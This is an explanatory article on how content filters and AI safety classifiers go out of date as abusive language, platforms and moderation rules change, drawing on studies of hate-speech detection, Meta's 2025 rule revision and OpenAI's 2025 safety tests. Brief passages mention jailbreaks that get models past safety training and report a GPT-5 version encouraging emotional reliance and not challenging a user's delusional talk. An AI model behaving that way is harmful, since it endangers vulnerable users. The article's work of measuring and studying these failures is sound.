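# Keeping harm mitigation current as abuse and the definition of harm change

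## What does it mean for harm mitigation to go out of date?

Harm mitigation refers to the trained components that detect harmful content, block it, or keep an AI system from producing it. Developers mostly build these components by collecting examples, labeling each one harmful or harmless under a written rule, and training a model until its outputs match the labels. The model therefore reflects the words people were using at the time, the site the examples came from, and the rule then in force, all of which change. Drift is the usual name for change over time in the content that a mitigation encounters or in the correct label for that content.

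### Where mitigation sits

The most familiar example is a content filter on a platform. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, uses technology and review teams to act on millions of pieces of content a day. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says human experts are in charge of writing the policies and designing, training and evaluating the AI systems that enforce them.

A guardrail does a similar job for a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. It is a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Safety training instead changes the model itself. Developers fine-tune the model (train it further on additional data) to decline harmful requests. Many developers use both guardrails and safety training, a strategy called defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as using several independent layers of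 safeguards, so that if one fails, others remain in place.

Some layers of harm mitigation go out of date faster than others. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) study detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. They point out that retraining a leading language model is slow and expensive, so the model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while an operator can retrain a separate detector much more often.

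Even a quick retraining schedule leaves a gap between the rule and the filter. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers of a traditional safety classifier curate thousands of examples under a policy, but the policy text itself is never an input. The classifier only approximates the line that the labels imply. If someone edits a sentence of the policy on Monday, the filter enforces the old sentence until people have relabelled examples and trained it again. (Some newer guardrails do take the policy as an input.)

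### Four changes to one post

Write x for a piece of content and y for its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Three quantities then describe what a filter faces:

- p(x) is how often each sort of content turns up.
- p(y) is the share of content that is harmful or harmless.
- p(y given x) is the chance that a particular piece of content deserves a particular label. In moderation this is more or less the rule, as people apply it.

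The harmful share of content is the sum, over all content, of p(y = 1 given x) × p(x), where p(x) describes the mix of posts and p(y = 1 given x) reflects the rule for what counts as harmful. The share can therefore rise because the mix of posts changed or because the rule became stricter, and it is impossible to tell which from the share alone.

A hypothetical gardening forum bans personal insults. Its filter, trained last year, correctly removes the post "Anyone who prunes roses in July is a clown."

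**New wording.** This summer members write "Anyone who prunes roses in July is a turnip." The harm and the rule are the same as before, but p(x) has changed because turnip insults used to be rare. If members insult each other about as often as before, p(y) has not changed. p(y given x) has not changed either, because a moderator would have removed that sentence last year too. Other new wording is harder to classify. "What a turnip!" used to be praise for a vegetable, and once it becomes a jibe, the same text needs a new label even though the rule hasn't changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) discusses a parallel from epidemiology, in which a pathogen mutates and produces new symptoms, and counts it as a change in both p(x) and p(y given x). Whether new slang changes p(y given x) depends on how much context one counts as part of x.

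**A new kind of harm.** A seller on the forum offers a £20 cure for roses pruned in July, but no such cure exists. The forum's rules already ban fraud, but the training examples contained none. The distribution of posts, p(x), changes, and the share that is harmful, p(y = 1), probably rises, while every older post keeps its label. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini et al., 2026) calls this expansionary drift. It distinguishes this from zoom-in drift, in which the training data contained such content, but so little that the model learned only a rough boundary there. An example would be if last year's training examples had included two fraud posts. If the rules had not mentioned fraud at all, the forum would need a new rule as well as new examples.

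**A new platform.** The forum's owner installs the same filter, with the same rule, under gardening videos. The post now reads "july pruners = clowns lol". p(x) changes almost everywhere, and p(y) usually changes too, since some sites are ruder than others. p(y given x) stays the same only if moderators on both sites apply the rule alike, which is a strong assumption. An existing platform can also change enough to be effectively new. González and colleagues cite Twitter's 2017 decision to double the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters. Friendly and hostile tweets both grew longer, but what counted as friendly or hostile did not change.

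Suppose the forum revises its rule to allow teasing about technique and prohibit only insults about who somebody is. The label for the original clown post changes from 1 to 0, even though its text is the same. This is definition change, in which p(x) stays the same, p(y given x) changes, and, in this case, p(y = 1) falls. It also happens with images, and *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) starts from the observation that one image can require different decisions under different rules.

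| Change | p(x) | p(y) | p(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | changes | same, if the harm is as common as before | same, unless an old phrase gains a new meaning |
| New kind of harm | changes | usually changes | same for older content |
| New platform | changes | usually changes | same only under the same rule, applied alike |
| Revised rule | same | usually changes | changes |

The last column matters most in practice because it shows whether an operator can easily notice the change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) calls a change in p(x) virtual drift and a change in p(y given x) real drift. Software can detect virtual drift without labels, but detecting real drift typically takes labelled data. The forum could spot its turnips by counting words, but this would not reveal the rule revision,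 because the incoming posts look exactly as they did the week before.

Counting words can also miss a change in abuse. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports a test on Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, in which the overall distance between earlier and later data stayed low (0.0775) and set off no alarm. Yet the rate of identity attacks rose by about three percentage points, and the estimated risk of missing toxic comments rose by a smaller amount. Whether such an alarm goes off depends on the threshold its designers choose, but the example shows that p(x), the overall distribution of inputs, can look stable while one harmful part of it changes.

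Researchers often assume that the fourth change does not occur. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that p(x) and p(y) may shift over time but that the label of a given prompt will not. This is reasonable for jailbreaks collected over ten months, but it means that success at updating their detector is evidence about the first three changes and not about revised rules.

### Measuring what a stale filter gets wrong

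Suppose the forum receives 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter sorts them like this:

| | Filter flags | Filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (900) | 45 | 855 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful posts missed, 20 / 100 or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, 45 / 900 or 5%. Recall, the share of harmful posts caught, is 0.80. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, is 80 / 125 or 0.64. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.71. Accuracy is 93.5%, only 3.5 percentage points more than a filter that flags nothing would score.

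Different changes damage different numbers. If half of the insults switch to "turnip" and the filter catches none of those, it catches 40 of 100. The false negative rate triples to 60% and the false positive rate does not move. Now go back to the original table and revise the rule instead, so that 60 of the 100 insults become permitted teasing. The filter still flags the same 125 posts. If it had been catching both sorts of insult equally well, only 32 of the 125 are now violations, and precision drops from 0.64 to 0.26. (A stricter rule would do its damage the other way, through misses.)

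A filter's precision can fall on a new platform even if its error rates stay the same, because harmful posts may be rarer there. For example, a filter that catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 0.64 when 10% of posts are harmful. When only 1% are harmful, it catches 80 harmful posts out of 10,000 and flags 495 harmless ones, so its precision drops to 0.14. Because F1 depends on precision, differences in F1 between two sites or two years partly reflect how much abuse there was.

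AUC avoids this. Most filters produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which to act. AUC is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on the threshold or on p(y). Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues (2024) chose it in *Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning* because most abuse datasets contain far more harmless than harmful items, and they add that F1 would have led them to the same conclusions. But a live filter runs at one threshold, and it can perform badly there even if its AUC is good. Piet and colleagues instead compare detectors by the false negative rate at a fixed false positive rate, 1% in one comparison and 0.1% in another, because they argue that a detector that keeps interrupting harmless users can't be deployed.

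Attack success rate and over-refusal are measures of a language model's safety training. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, which is equivalent to a false negative rate. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is equivalent to a false positive.

### Updating a filter, and what it forgets

To repair its filter, the forum has to retrain it and choose which data to use. The option that takes the least compute is sequential fine-tuning, which trains the current filter on only the new fraud examples and repeats this for each later kind of abuse. But training on the new task overwrites the old skill. Cossu and colleagues give the textbook example of a network that learns to recognise handwritten 0s and 1s, then 2s and 3s, and so on up to 9. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy on the earlier digits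 ends up near zero because the network only predicts the latest pair. A large loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. In a language model, it can compromise safety, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model fine-tuned from the open Nemotron 3 Super.

The other extreme is joint training, which uses all the old and new data together. It is the usual upper reference point, but the developer has to retrain on everything for every addition. Continual learning is the study of approaches between these extremes, which train a model on a sequence of tasks or periods while trying to keep what it learned before. The most popular is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into each new round.

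Stored examples are not always necessary for replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a very small language model trained in turn on four exercises with three-digit numbers, including adding, reversing and sorting. Mixing in examples the model had generated eliminated forgetting. But the correct answers to these exercises never change, and Cossu and colleagues warn that replay can fail under real drift, because the old and new examples then train the model toward incompatible answers. If the forum replays last year's clown posts with last year's labels, it trains the model on a rule that no longer applies.

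Testing the model on every harm after each round of training measures forgetting. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) arranges the results in a square table. Here is one for the forum, with invented AUC scores. The third harm is posting another member's home address.

| After training on | Insults | Fraud | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: insults | **0.90** | 0.55 | 0.50 |
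| Round 2: fraud | 0.78 | **0.88** | 0.52 |
| Round 3: addresses | 0.66 | 0.80 | **0.91** |

The diagonal, in bold, holds the scores just after learning, with an average of 0.90. The bottom row holds the final scores, with an average of 0.79. Forgetting is the score just after learning minus the final score:

- insults: 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24
- fraud: 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08

The filter was trained on addresses last, so forgetting can't yet be measured for them. Average forgetting over the other two harms is 0.16. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it backward transfer. Forgetting can also be negative, which means that later training helped with an earlier harm.

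Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, prefer to subtract the current score from the best past score. In their example, accuracy on a task starts at 0.7, rises to 0.8 after the next round, then falls to 0.6 and 0.5. The simple difference is 0.2, while their measure gives 0.3 because it includes the improvement that the model gained and then lost. They also name the opposite failure, intransigence, in which a model retains old tasks so strongly that it fails to learn the new one. Intransigence is the jointly trained model's score on the newest task minus the updated model's score on that task. If joint training reached 0.93 on addresses, the forum's filter would have an intransigence of 0.02.

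These calculations assume that the old test labels are still right. Revising a rule makes the labels it affects wrong, so a filter that correctly allows the clown post scores lower on last year's test. Cossu and colleagues therefore treat some forgetting as desirable. An operator has to relabel the old test items before treating falling scores as a sign that the filter has got worse.

Omrani and colleagues report average performance on a long sequence of real abuse-detection tasks, both just after a model learns each task and at the end of training. With sequential fine-tuning, one of their models averaged an AUC of 0.882 just after learning each task and 0.518 at the end, barely better than guessing. The same design reached 0.873 when trained on all the tasks together, so the tasks were learnable together and training on them in sequence caused the drop. A second design fell less, from 0.878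 to 0.617. The sequence follows the datasets' publication dates, and the platform, period, harm and definition can all change at once from one dataset to the next, so the averages cannot show how much of the loss each change caused.

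## How fast does abuse change, over time and between platforms?

To measure how fast a filter becomes outdated, researchers have to compare its results on older and newer content while changing as little else as possible. Most abuse datasets cover too short a period for this. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot reveal drift, however researchers split it. Dated datasets include news comments, tweets and Reddit posts, and the performance losses measured on them vary greatly.

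### Why a random split hides drift

Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting a dataset at random, training on most of it and testing on the rest. Suppose the gardening forum does this with a year of posts, and "turnip" became an insult in September. A random split puts some of the autumn posts into the training data, so the filter learns the new insult before the test. A chronological split trains the filter on posts from January to August and tests it on later ones. The training data then has no examples of "turnip" as an insult, just as a live filter's training data has none of a new insult when it first appears.

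A chronological split can mislead too, because the later posts may be harder to classify. A better design is to train two classifiers on equal amounts of data, one on posts from before the test period and one on posts from the whole period, and test both on the same later posts. Any difference between their scores then comes from the timing of the training data.

How posts are split into training and test sets can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy. In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) compared random and chronological splits on five sets of social media posts used for rumour detection, a task related to abuse detection. On one set of 1,490 tweets, the best model's accuracy was 0.838 with a random split and 0.415 when it was trained on the oldest tweets and tested on the newest, while guessing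 scored 0.24. On a set of posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform, the best model's accuracy fell only from 0.955 to 0.946.

The larger gap probably arises in part because several users often post the same rumour, so a random split can put copies in both the training and the test data. Mu and colleagues conclude that the models do well on test posts only when they closely resemble the training posts. A random split therefore rewards a model for recognising old rumours, while a live system also has to handle new ones.

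### Gradual drift and sudden breaks

The evidence closest to ordinary moderation comes from a large German newspaper whose staff check every reader comment before publishing it. Justen, Müller and Niemann (*No Time Like the Present*, 2022) obtained 256,173 comments submitted to the newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. These include the 16,850 that moderators rejected, which can't be collected from the public site.

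Justen and colleagues trained one classifier on comments from roughly the first year, and a control on the same number of comments from the whole period. Both were fairly simple models that used the frequencies of 3,000 common words and word pairs. Over the last eight months of comments, the control had an F1 of 0.632 and the classifier with older data had 0.590. The monthly scores are more informative:

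| Test month | F1, trained on older comments | F1, trained on whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

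The score of the classifier trained on older data fell by 0.182 in seven months, but not all of that drop is due to ageing. The control's score fell by 0.121 over the same period, even though about a third of its training data came from those months. Later comments may have been harder to classify, and the share of abusive comments may have varied from month to month, since Justen and colleagues balanced the two classes only across the whole dataset. The gap between the classifiers avoids both problems because both were tested on the same comments.

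The gap averages 0.036 from November to February and 0.097 from March to June. It more than doubled in March, as COVID-19 came to dominate the news, and stayed wide. So this newspaper's filter performed slightly worse in ordinary months, then suddenly much worse in March. The sudden drop was probably larger than the gap suggests, because the control was also trained mostly on comments from before the pandemic.

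Justen and colleagues also split the comments into five consecutive four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 on later comments, but by little or nothing on earlier ones. They attribute this difference to new stories adding to the vocabulary of old ones instead of replacing it. If that is right, a newspaper loses little by training on its most recent comments.

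Justen and colleagues summarise two earlier results that are consistent with this. Müller and Salathé (2020) tested classifiers of attitudes to vaccines, which lost about 20% of their performance in the early months of 2020. Florio and colleagues (2020) trained hate speech classifiers on 4,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on 2,000 tweets a month from September 2018 to February 2019. Within those six months, the F1 score of a classifier built on BERT, a Google language model, fell by 0.227, and that of a simpler classifier fell by 0.284. The training tweets were already at least eight months old when the test period began, so the classifiers kept getting worse after any initial drop.

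During an emergency, language can change enough within days to make a classifier perform worse. Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*, studied this with about 22,000 tweets from 17 days around Hurricane Sandy's landfall in New York in 2012. The task was to identify tweets relevant to the storm rather than abusive ones. They trained BERT either on tweets from the first half of the period or on the same number from both halves, and tested it on tweets from the second half. F1 was 6.5 points lower (0.065 on the scale used above) when BERT was trained only on the earlier tweets.

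Pramanick and colleagues repeated the comparison on two collections covering 26 and 19 crises and found average losses of 4.4 and 4.1 points. These collections came from keyword searches, which limits their vocabulary and may make the drift look smaller. The losses are modest, but they come entirely from the timing of the training data, and users had no obvious reason to evade a classifier that detects storm reports.

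### New topics and new words

Much of the language a filter fails to recognise comes from new subjects rather than new insults. Justen and colleagues list the words that first appeared during their test months. In March and April 2020 the most common was "corona", with 3,019 uses, followed mostly by words for the virus, virologists, masks and panic buying. The list for January and February includes a politician's surname and the town of Hanau. Few of these words are insults, but a classifier that relies on word frequencies has no data on any of them.

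Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) assembled 10,000 Persian tweets for *ParsHate*, 1,000 for each year from 2013 to 2022. Three native speakers labelled every tweet under the same guidelines, so the definition of hate did not change between years. Vocabulary, measured by the ratio of distinct words to total words, was most varied in 2013–2015. To separate topics from the rest of the vocabulary, they masked the names of people, places and organisations. This reduced the variety, especially in 2013 and 2014, but the early years remained more varied than the later ones, so changing names in the news explain only part of the difference.

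A harmless change of wording can reverse a moderation decision even when the topic stays the same. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaces one expression with a coinage of the same meaning from 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling". Since the meaning is the same, a classifier should give both sentences the same label. Six models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 9.4%, and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, did so in 2.9% and had the highest F1. Several models never changed a label, but most of those gave every sentence the same one. Few of the coinages are slurs, so the result concerns unfamiliar words in general.

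Old words that acquire a hateful sense are a different problem. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) started from 21,263 entries in existing lists of abusive words and kept 19 English terms that have both a harmless and a derogatory sense, such as "snowflake". They checked each term in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024, and found that the harmless senses have survived alongside the hateful ones. A forum that blocked "snowflake" would therefore remove posts about snow as well as posts that use the word as an insult. They also cite earlier work in which keyword matching produced false positive rates as high as 76%.

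HALTT covers more than two centuries, but it doesn't measure how fast words turn hateful. Its corpora leave out 1965 to 2000, and its frequency counts don't distinguish between senses. All 19 terms moved from neutral to derogatory, which Franzese and colleagues attribute to their sources, since newspaper editors printed few slurs and the modern posts come largely from extremist forums. Words that a targeted group has reclaimed move in the other direction, but the lexicon contains none. The lexicon is also incomplete. Language models did much of the selection, and repeated runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20%.

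### How soon coded words follow a ban

Moderation can itself change the words people use. In April 2012 Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) covers 2.4 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014 that used one of 17 restricted hashtags or one of 672 altered spellings. The average share of posts with an altered spelling was 13.1 percentage points higher after the ban than before it. The share did not change significantly on Twitter, which had not restricted the hashtags. The ban therefore probably caused the increase, although the Twitter sample was small (4,043 tweets) and the two sites had somewhat different users.

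The delay between a ban and the use of altered spellings is harder to measure. Stewart and colleagues compared spellings one week and ten weeks after the ban, counting how many letters a user had to add, remove or replace to get from the original hashtag to the altered one. One week after the ban, newcomers, who had been posting this material for less than ten weeks, were already using more heavily altered spellings than established members. But some variation exists without a ban, since 15% of the Twitter posts also contained an altered spelling. The one-week result therefore shows that altered spellings were available almost immediately, but not how long users took on average to adopt them.

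The spellings also kept changing after the ban, and those furthest from the originals became more common over the following two years. A filter based on the spellings from the first weeks would therefore have needed further updates. Newcomers drove the trend, while individual members tended to return to standard spellings the longer they stayed. Stewart and colleagues suggest that some newcomers may have been banned users with new accounts, who altered their spelling more heavily to avoid another ban.

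Posts that used altered hashtags to get past the ban discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community did, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), which summarises an earlier study by some of the same researchers. A filter's false negative rate does not capture this difference, because it counts every missed post equally.

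*Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (2024) cites research that found that the manosphere, a network of misogynist communities, coins words faster than other extremist groups. One lexicon of manosphere language contains more than 36 new hateful words for women, but that count has no time span, so it can't be converted to a yearly rate.

Abuse can also be coded without new words, through sarcasm or historical references. Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, on tweets from all ten years. Its F1 was 0.84 on explicit hate and below 0.05 on implicit hate. Implicit hate made up 7% of the hateful tweets but 31% of the hateful tweets it missed. The model had been trained on every period, so a filter's failures on coded abuse aren't all due to its age.

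### Do larger and newer models drift less?

The classifiers in the German and Italian studies are small by current standards. Large language models are trained on far more text, so they might cope better with change. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested this by having their 20 models label Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. Its training data extend to October 2023, later than any of the posts, so a simple lack of recent text can't explain the fall. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older word associations because their training data contain more evidence for them.

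A fall in the share of hateful posts could explain much of this change, because F1 depends on how common they are. Other scores in the same study imply that they became rarer. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, as it would if it labeled every post harmless. In that case, its F1 on harmless posts is 2q / (1 + q), where q is the share of posts that are harmless. Solving for q gives about 50% in 2017 and 71% in 2022, so the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%.

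Combining these shares with GPT-4o's scores on both labels gives its approximate error rates:

| GPT-4o | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hateful posts caught | 81% | 81% |
| Share of harmless posts wrongly flagged | 31% | 36% |
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Even if both error rates had stayed at their 2017 values, the change in the mix of posts would have reduced F1 to about 0.63, which accounts for roughly four-fifths of the fall. GPT-4o wrongly flagged a somewhat larger share of harmless posts, but it did not miss a larger share of hateful ones. The same calculation suggests that FLAN-T5-xl, an older and smaller open model, did miss more, with the share of hateful posts it caught falling from about 74% to 66%.

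For most models in the study, larger versions had a higher average F1 on the Reddit posts, but they were not reliably more stable. In the test with new words, the largest version of FLAN-Alpaca changed its label in 14.1% of pairs, compared with 4.0% for the next size down. The RoBERTa version trained on one round of examples that people had written to fool a classifier did better than the three versions trained on more rounds.

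GPT-5, a newer model, labelled the Persian tweets without any examples. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes, was 0.91 for 2022 and 0.60 for 2013. A version of Llama 3 trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 showed a similar difference, scoring 0.88 for 2022 and 0.58 for 2013. The early tweets were hard even for a model trained on tweets from those years. When Bokaei and colleagues trained Llama 3 on all ten years, it scored only 0.64 for 2013, against 0.90 for 2022. The version trained on recent tweets scored 0.06 to 0.12 lower than this one for 2013–2015. That is a better estimate of the effect of drift, measured here backward in time, than the full difference between 2013 and 2022.

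Newer and larger models often start with higher scores, but there is little evidence that their scores fall more slowly over time, and both GPT-4o and GPT-5 now have stronger successors. Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to settle this. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked their models on four static hate speech benchmarks and compared those rankings with the ranking from the year-by-year test. The correlations were slightly negative, between −0.28 and −0.15, with margins of error that included zero, so an operator can't assume that the model that scores best on a static benchmark will cope best with change.

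### Moving a filter to new data

A classifier's performance can drop more when it is moved to another platform than over months on the same one, though few studies isolate the effect of the platform itself. Most take a classifier trained on one dataset and test it on another, which can change the topics, the mix of posts and the labelling rules together.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a dataset of English tweets labelled for offensive language. The model's macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID's own test set and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA, another dataset of tweets, so the score fell by 0.364 without any change of platform. Changing the language as well lowered the score by a further 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic, less than the change of dataset did.

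Ren and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to labelling standards. OLID's labels emphasise profanity and direct insults, while MLMA includes many indirect discriminatory remarks. The mix of posts also contributes, since about a third of OLID's posts are offensive, compared with 88% of the English test posts from MLMA. On OLID the classifier caught 67.9% of offensive posts and, judging by its macro-F1, wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. With the same error rates on MLMA, its macro-F1 would still have fallen to about 0.61, which is roughly half of the measured loss.

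How much performance a detector loses on a new dataset depends heavily on the pair of datasets. Ren and colleagues cite a comparison of four English datasets by Swamy and colleagues (2019), in which macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points. The training data can also make a difference. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes detectors trained on synthetic posts, which a language model wrote in the voices of different personas. The best detector had an F1 above 70% on three of four benchmarks with different sources and labelling schemes. An operator who moves a filter to a new site can't look up the expected loss, and has to label a sample of posts from that site to measure it.

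### Measured rates

The table collects the main measurements. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data and task | Classifier | What changed | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| German news comments, abuse (Justen and colleagues) | Word frequencies | Up to eight months after training | F1 gap to the control of 0.04 before the pandemic and 0.10 during it |
| Italian tweets, hate speech (Florio and colleagues) | BERT; a simpler model | Six months of tests | F1 down 0.227; 0.284 |
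| Hurricane tweets, relevance (Pramanick and colleagues) | BERT | First to second half of 17 days | F1 down 0.065 |
| Reddit posts, hate speech (Di Bonaventura and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 2017 to 2022 | F1 down 0.16, mostly from a changed mix of posts |
| Persian tweets, hate speech (Bokaei and colleagues) | Llama 3 | Trained on 2020–2023, tested on 2013–2015 | Macro-F1 0.06 to 0.12 below training on all years |
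| Rumours on Twitter and Weibo (Mu and colleagues) | Best model on each dataset | Random split to chronological split | Accuracy down 0.01 to 0.42 |
| English tweets, offensive language (Ren and colleagues) | Multilingual BERT | New dataset | Macro-F1 down 0.364, about half from a changed mix of posts |

These figures can't be combined into a single half-life, the time in which a filter loses half of its performance. The rows use different tasks and scores, and some compare a filter with its own past while others compare it with a filter trained on fresher data. A half-life also assumes that a filter loses the same proportion of its performance in every equal period, which the German newspaper's filter did not. Its decline from November to February implies a half-life of about 21 months, but its fall from February to March implies less than six months, so a retraining schedule based on the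 winter figure would have been too slow. From March to May, its F1 rose slightly.

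## What happens when the rule itself changes?

New slang usually leaves the labels on old posts correct, so the gardening forum's filter can learn "turnip" from new examples alone. A revised rule makes some of the old labels wrong, and retraining the filter on those posts with their old labels reinforces the old rule.

### A 3% change in labels

Suppose a platform has an archive of 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 were harmful under the old rule. The new rule permits 200 of those and forbids 100 others, which leaves 900 harmful posts. Only 300 labels have changed, or 3%. A filter that reproduces the old rule perfectly now performs like this:

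| | Filter flags | Filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful under the new rule (900) | 800 | 100 |
| Harmless under the new rule (9,100) | 200 | 8,900 |

With the revision, its precision falls from 100% to 80% (800 / 1,000) and its recall from 100% to 89% (800 / 900). Accuracy is still 97% because most posts are harmless under either rule, so an operator who watches only accuracy would barely notice the drop.

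Wrong labels can be more common in the training data than in the archive. A random sample of 1,000 archived posts contains about 30 wrong labels. But harmful posts are rare, so an operator might instead store 500 harmful and 500 harmless posts to give the filter enough harmful examples. About 100 of the stored harmful posts are now permitted, and five or six of the harmless ones are now forbidden, so more than 10% of the labels are wrong.

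The newly permitted posts are much easier to find than the newly forbidden ones. All 200 are among the 1,000 posts labelled harmful, so reviewers only have to reread a tenth of the archive. The 100 newly forbidden posts are among the other 9,000, about one in 90, and the old labels don't help reviewers identify them. Relabelling therefore tends to take less work when a platform narrows its rule than when it widens it.

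### Meta narrows its rule

Platforms revise their rules often. Meta's published version history for its former hate speech rule lists 25 versions between May 2018 and February 2024, with eight in 2020 and one in 2023. Many of those revisions may have been small, but Meta made a substantial one on 7 January 2025.

Meta's current rule, *Hateful conduct*, comes with a record of deletions and additions. Meta deleted comparing women to household objects and calling transgender or non-binary people "it" from its list of banned dehumanising speech. It explicitly allowed allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, and arguments for limiting certain military, police and teaching jobs by gender. Most of the changes relaxed the rule, but Meta also added a mention of arguing for a group's incarceration to its ban on calls for political exclusion. Labels can therefore change in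 both directions, as in the archive example.

Outsiders have difficulty telling which labels changed. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, listed comparisons of Black people to farm equipment among the newly permitted content, but Meta had moved that ban to a different entry, as The Independent noted. In *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025), Axios reported that users could now call ethnic groups "filth". Meta did delete its entry on filth, but its new list of banned insults includes allegations of "dirtiness", so it is unclear from the public text whether the insult is allowed. The Independent also noted that the public text only summarises the far more detailed rules that moderators apply, which Meta usually keeps secret. A researcher therefore can't reliably use the summary to relabel an archive labelled under the old rule.

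Schneider quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying the company was removing restrictions that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". The free speech group FIRE welcomed the wider package of moderation changes as close to its own recommendations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, objected that Meta was applying its new standard selectively, in particular by allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people. Some experts told Axios that the changes could chill speech online and lead to more violence offline. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had deleted a sentence from its old rule saying that hate speech may promote offline violence.

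### OpenAI adds harms to its tests

In October 2025, OpenAI said it was adding non-suicidal mental health emergencies and emotional reliance on AI to its baseline safety tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Emotional reliance here means signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A warm reply that encouraged such an attachment might have passed every earlier test.

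The company also ran the new tests on the version of GPT-5 that it had released in August, before the tests existed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of responses that did not break the relevant policy:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm intent (existing) | 87.4% | 93.3% |
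| Extremism (existing) | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The August model had not become any worse since its release, but it did badly on something OpenAI had just started to measure. Its low scores, and so the size of the gap, are partly due to OpenAI building the new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often the model failed in everyday use. OpenAI estimates that only 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. After the update, scores rose on ten of the eleven existing tests and fell slightly on the other, extremism.

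Labels for these harms are also less certain than labels for, say, spam. Clinicians judging whether a response was desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even a perfect model would get different scores from different clinicians.

Critics questioned whether the update went far enough. City AM's *ChatGPT* called it an "illusion of care" and argued that the chatbot's compliance and empathy, which make it engaging, may also create risks. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* described a test in which the model did not at first challenge a character who talked of "purifying" himself and his wife with fire.

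In 2026 OpenAI changed how much of a user's history ChatGPT considers when judging risk by giving the model short summaries of safety-relevant context from earlier conversation. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. The same message can now call for a different response depending on what the user wrote before, so a test set of single messages can't represent the new rule, even if it is carefully relabeled. The summaries, which scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, can also introduce errors.

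### Classifiers that take the rule as an input

An ordinary filter computes a label f(x) from the content x alone, so a new rule requires a new f. A policy-reading classifier computes f(x, P), where P is the text of the policy, so the operator can change the rule by editing P, without changing the model.

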